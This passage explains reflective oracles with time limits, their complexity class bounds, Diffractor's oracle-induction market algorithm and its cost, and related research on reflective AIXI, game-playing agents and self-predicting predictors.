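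Such a sentence belongs to the existential theory of the reals. Algorithms can decide sentences in this theory using memory polynomial in the sentence's length, even though a computer can't try all of the infinitely many values the unknowns could take. Our sentence is exponentially long, so exponential memory is enough to decide it, and the oracle class lies inside EXPSPACE.

More precisely, the oracle class is inside succ∃R. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) defines this class for exponentially long sentences that a small circuit can describe, and places it between NEXP (exponential time with guessing) and EXPSPACE. Our sentence is of this type because a small circuit can produce any requested piece of it by following one run of one machine for C steps.

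How much this improves on EXPSPACE depends on how hard it is to decide the ordinary, short sentences. *The Existential Theory of the Reals with Summation Operators* (2024) proves that if this is no harder than NP, succ∃R equals NEXP, and if it is as hard as anything in PSPACE, succ∃R equals EXPSPACE.

The oracle class is restricted in a second way. If we instead add the condition that the machine outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, we get a sentence that is true exactly when the answer is no. Every problem in the oracle class therefore has a sentence of this type for each answer, while a problem in succ∃R needs one only for yes.

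That leaves a gap between EXP and succ∃R, and any power the oracle has beyond EXP must come from circular queries. If no machine we need to consider can lead, through its queries, back to a query about itself, we can put the queries in order, starting with those about machines that make no queries, and work out each answer from earlier ones. When a probability equals the threshold, we can choose 0 as the answer. There are exponentially many queries and each takes at most exponential time, so the calculation stays within EXP.

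Circular queries, such as the liar machine's, have no answer we can compute first, so we have to solve for many answers at once. It isn't clear whether this lets the oracle solve anything outside EXP. A proof that it does would be a major result, because it would show that EXP is smaller than EXPSPACE. By a standard argument that pads inputs with extra symbols, this would imply that P is smaller than PSPACE, which also appears to be unproved.

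## Using the oracle for prediction and for agents

Diffractor first used the time-limited oracle to build a new version of logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to statements that one could check by computation but hasn't yet, such as "the 10^50th binary digit of π is 1".

### Probabilities as market prices

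A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices. A share in a statement B pays one dollar if B is true, so if B has probability 1/4, traders can buy or sell shares at 25 cents. The traders are programs that trade every day. A theorem prover, called the deductive process, gradually rules out possible worlds, which are assignments of true or false to every statement. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited, counting only the worlds not yet ruled out. A logical inductor sets prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit.

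Setting prices is difficult because the traders react to today's prices, which must in turn account for those reactions. In the 2016 algorithm, each trader submits its trades as a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden change in what it buys. The algorithm then finds suitable prices with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's theorem, which reflective oracles rely on, so Diffractor suggested that one could have discovered logical induction by starting from reflective oracles. In Diffractor's version, called oracle induction, traders query the oracle about the prices.

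### How the oracle inductor works

The oracle inductor is a program that outputs a random string of bits each day. The price of a statement B about the bits is the probability that the string makes B true. Let f(t) be the number of steps a trader may take on day t, and l(t) the number of bits the market considers. The program does the following:

1. With probability 1/2^(t+3), it outputs l(t) fair coin flips and stops. This gives every string enough probability for binary search to measure it accurately.
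2. Otherwise, it draws f(t) random bits and treats them as a trader's program, which favours short programs. It also draws a budget, which is b dollars with probability 1/2^b.
3. It queries the oracle on whether the trader might go over budget.
4. If not, it runs the trader for up to f(t) steps. The trader outputs a claim B, such as "bit 3 is 1 or bit 7 is 0". If the trader might go over budget, runs out of time, makes a forbidden query or makes an impossible claim, the program uses a claim that is always true.
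5. It outputs a string from an approximation of the market's own distribution, conditioned on B being true.

The budget test works like the satisfiability query. The program asks the oracle about a machine that picks an earlier day and a world at random, then outputs 1 if that world was still possible and the trader's losses there exceeded b − 1 dollars. If any such case exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 1/((t − 1) × 2^l(t−1)), so the program uses half that number as the threshold.

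In the last step, the program builds the string one bit at a time. For each bit, it checks whether B still allows both values. If so, it uses binary search to find the probability, under the market's own distribution, that the string fits B and the bits chosen so far, and then the probability that it also has a 1 in the next place. It chooses 1 with probability equal to the second divided by the first. On day 10 with l = 20, each search takes 52 rounds.

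The program therefore queries its own output on the same day. Suppose the market covers only one bit, and ignore rounding. The program flips a fair coin 2% of the time. It draws a trader that claims the bit is 1 in 6% of cases, and one that claims it is 0 in 2%. In the other 90%, the claim is always true, so the program copies its own distribution. If P is the probability that it outputs 1, then P = 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.9P, which gives P = 0.7, the same price as without the copying.

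Now suppose the traders making up that 8% all ask the oracle whether P is above 1/2, and claim the bit is 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If P were above 1/2, they would all claim 0 and P would be 0.1. If P were below 1/2, they would all claim 1 and P would be 0.9. So P must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers at random, as it does for the liar machine. The 2016 algorithm requires a trader's strategy to be a continuous function of the price, so it doesn't allow this one.

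### Why no trader can exploit the market

Every day, the trader and the market each spread one dollar over the possible worlds. If x is the true world, the trader receives T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) and P(x) are the amounts the trader and the market placed on x.

Suppose the market gives B probability 1/4 and the trader claims B. The trader's dollar is spread over the worlds where B is true in proportion to the market's probabilities, so it puts four times as much on each of them as the market does. The trader receives 4 dollars if B is true, a gain of 3, and loses the dollar if B is false. With 25 cents instead of a dollar, the trader gains 75 cents or loses 25, the same as buying one share at 25 cents. Selling one share is the same as placing 75 cents on B being false.

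This betting game doesn't reward traders for reporting what they believe. If the market gives B probability 0.5 and a trader believes it is 0.6, the trader expects to earn 20 cents by betting its whole dollar on B, but only 4 cents by splitting the dollar 60–40 to match its belief. Trades still move prices in the right direction, but Diffractor found it slightly worrying that one can't infer a trader's beliefs from its bets.

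Three theorems together show that no trader running in less than f(t) steps exploits the market:

- **Theorem 1.** If such a trader exploits the market, it also does so with some finite budget. Rounding can make its losses look up to about \$1.33 larger than they are, so if it never loses more than b dollars, a budget of b + 3 never interferes with its trades.
- **Theorem 2.** If a trader with a budget exploits the market, so does the "supertrader", which combines all traders and budgets in the proportions in which the program draws them. A trader with budget b loses at most b + 1/4 dollars. Weighting these losses by 1/2^b and adding them up gives at most \$2.25, while a fixed share of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
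- **Theorem 3.** The supertrader doesn't exploit the market. The market's distribution is almost the same as the supertrader's, so T(x)/P(x) is always close to 1 or below it. The supertrader gains at most 1/2^t dollars on day t, which adds up to no more than one dollar over all days.

### What the oracle inductor costs

The oracle has to be right about every machine that the program queries. Diffractor proves that a time limit of order l³ + t³l² + lf + f log f is enough. For t = 10, l = 20 and f = 100, ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2, the terms are:

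| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| l³ | 8,000 | binary searches for each of the l output bits |
| t³l² | 400,000 | arithmetic in the budget test |
| lf | 2,000 | writing out the trader's claim for each output bit |
| f log f | 664 | simulating the trader |
| Total | 410,664 | |

The budget test accounts for about 97% of the total. It adds as many as t fractions whose numerators and denominators can have about tl digits, and multiplying two such numbers by long multiplication takes about (tl)² steps.

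A limit of 411,000 steps is small for an ordinary program, but here a computer must first work out the oracle's answers. If it used the game from the existence proof, it would have to consider up to about 2^411,001 queries, a number with nearly 124,000 digits. Although the oracle inductor is computable, nobody could run it this way.

### Two conjectures

Diffractor shows how to translate a logical-induction trader into an oracle-induction trader if the trader meets two conditions. Its trades must be computable in polynomial time, and it must never lose more than one dollar on a day's trades, even if every share it buys becomes worthless and every share it sells pays out. A trader that risks at most five dollars a day can divide its trades by five, so the second condition only excludes traders whose daily risk has no fixed limit.

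Almost all the traders in the 2016 proofs meet these conditions, but two need changes. One exploits a market whose prices are too high or too low on average even though the answers eventually become available. The other exploits a market that becomes exploitable if some statement is assumed true. Diffractor's first conjecture is that traders risking at most one dollar a day can exploit both kinds of market. If so, oracle induction has all the desirable properties of logical induction.

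The second conjecture is that resisting one kind of trader doesn't guarantee resisting the other. Some polynomial-time logical-induction trader would exploit an oracle inductor that is safe from its own polynomial-time traders, and some oracle-induction trader would exploit a logical inductor. One reason to expect the claim about logical inductors to hold is that an oracle-induction trader can choose its claim at random, and the equivalent list of share purchases may be too long to write in polynomial time. Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of either conjecture.

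### Two ways to handle self-reference

Logical induction can also handle statements about its own prices, such as a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 1/2. The 2016 paper proves that the price of this statement approaches 1/2 as n grows. The price gets so close that no permitted trader can profit from knowing which side of 1/2 it is on. A reflective oracle gives the liar machine a probability of exactly 1/2 from the start, rather than approaching it over time.

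A time-limited reflective oracle is exactly right, but only about machines that run within its limit. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to the outputs of much slower programs, and can learn patterns in those outputs long before anyone could run the programs. But its guarantee applies only in the long run, so its price on any particular day may be badly wrong. Oracle induction uses a reflective oracle to set each day's prices and relies on the market to learn about everything beyond the oracle's limit.

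### A reflective AIXItl

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, giving more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. As with Solomonoff induction, its hypotheses don't include worlds that contain another agent of its kind. In 2015 Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor gave both the agent and its hypotheses access to an unlimited reflective oracle, so an AIXI-like agent can consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself.

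AIXItl has a similar problem. It runs every decision program of up to l bits for up to t steps and follows the one that predicts the most reward, among those proven not to overestimate their own reward. This takes about t × 2^l steps per action. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, AIXItl needs about a billion steps, but each program it runs gets at most 1,000, which is too few to simulate another AIXItl.

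In a 2018 post on the time-limited oracle, Diffractor expects that a reflective AIXItl can be built but doesn't build one, and no one seems to have published an attempt since. Based on the methods described so far, the agent might choose between two actions with the one-query rule from the 2015 paper, using a machine that simulates a possible future after each action. The machine would query the oracle again whenever the simulation reached a later choice by the agent or a rival, so each agent's hypotheses could include other agents of this kind.

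Learning from experience is harder to fit within a time limit. With no limit, an agent can draw worlds at random until one reproduces everything it has observed. After 100 bits that each had probability 1/2, this takes about 2^100 attempts on average. A time-limited agent could instead forecast each bit as the oracle inductor does, by dividing one probability by another. But it would have to query the oracle about a machine that runs a world from the beginning. If a world takes 1,000 steps per observation and the agent has made 10,000 observations, that machine needs 10 million steps, so the oracle's limit would have to grow as the agent makes more observations. Diffractor thought oracle induction might lead to a variant of AIXI.

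*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a reason for leaving time limits out. AIXI has so much computing power that it never needs to save effort or use a calculator, so Wyeth doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how limited agents should think. He tried to design an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded there was little of interest to find. He now studies how an agent with unlimited computation should act when it is part of its world.

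### Later work with unlimited oracles

Diffractor also applied a reflective AIXI with no time limit to puzzles about observers. In one puzzle, a machine creates either one person or two, depending on a coin toss. The agent gives each outcome probability 1/2, because specifying which of the two people it is takes an extra bit, and this cancels out the effect of there being two.

Wyeth and colleagues study players who begin with beliefs about one another's strategies and update them as they play. A player can be sure of learning an opponent's strategy only if its initial beliefs give that strategy some probability. Adding the opponent's best strategy to those beliefs may change the player's own best strategy, which the opponent's beliefs must then include, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the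 best responses to beliefs about strategies in the set. They prove that players with beliefs of this kind eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. The earlier paper by Leike and colleagues suggested this result but did not fully prove it.

For games with unknown rules, the players use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a possible world at random according to their beliefs, acts for a while as if it were real, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1. These strategies are limit-computable, but the paper puts no limit on their running time. Wyeth and colleagues note that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about one another must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But they find it hard to justify assuming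 that everyone shares the same oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy can then treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and cooperate. The paper introduces an alternative oracle that answers queries about a single predictor, which is a weighted mixture of all the machines that use the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists and that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any world that one of these machines generates.

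Resource-limited reflective oracles limit the number of queries a machine can make but not its running time. Before each output bit, the machine must compute its query limit without using the oracle and then stay within it, though it can still run forever between queries. The existence proof needs this query limit, which also means that agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. In return, a machine that never halts adds nothing to the forecasts, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle may assign that machine's missing probability to either output.

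Predicting one's own actions creates another difficulty. Wyeth describes an example from Diffractor in which an agent wants to swim to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but isn't sure it would choose to swim once in the water. It may never jump in and never find out. An earlier paper on self-predicting agents avoided such cases with a technical assumption, which Wyeth says comes close to assuming the conclusion. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the assumption fails for Solomonoff-type predictors. They also prove convergence without it for agents that plan further ahead as time passes, although these agents converge to an equilibrium relative to their own beliefs. Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a simpler one, but his attempt contains an error, which he has marked in the post.

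Kusum studies only prediction. Suppose every even bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Standard Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern, but Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns every computable rule of this kind. The number of mistakes depends on the length of the rule. If the rule's description and the constant in the theorem come to 100 bits, the predictor is expected to make at most about 3,466 forecasts that are off by more than 0.1.

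Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts close to 70%, about 70% of the bits it gives those forecasts for are 1 in the long run. The comparable general theorem for logical inductors only guarantees that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Proving that the error converges to zero requires an extra condition on when the answers arrive. Kusum's predictor has an easier task, because it sees each bit before forecasting the next.

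The work sets no limit on running time. The proofs compare the predictor with hypotheses that look up its forecasts and adjust them, much as traders in oracle induction query the market's prices. A time-limited version therefore seems possible, but nobody appears to have proved one.
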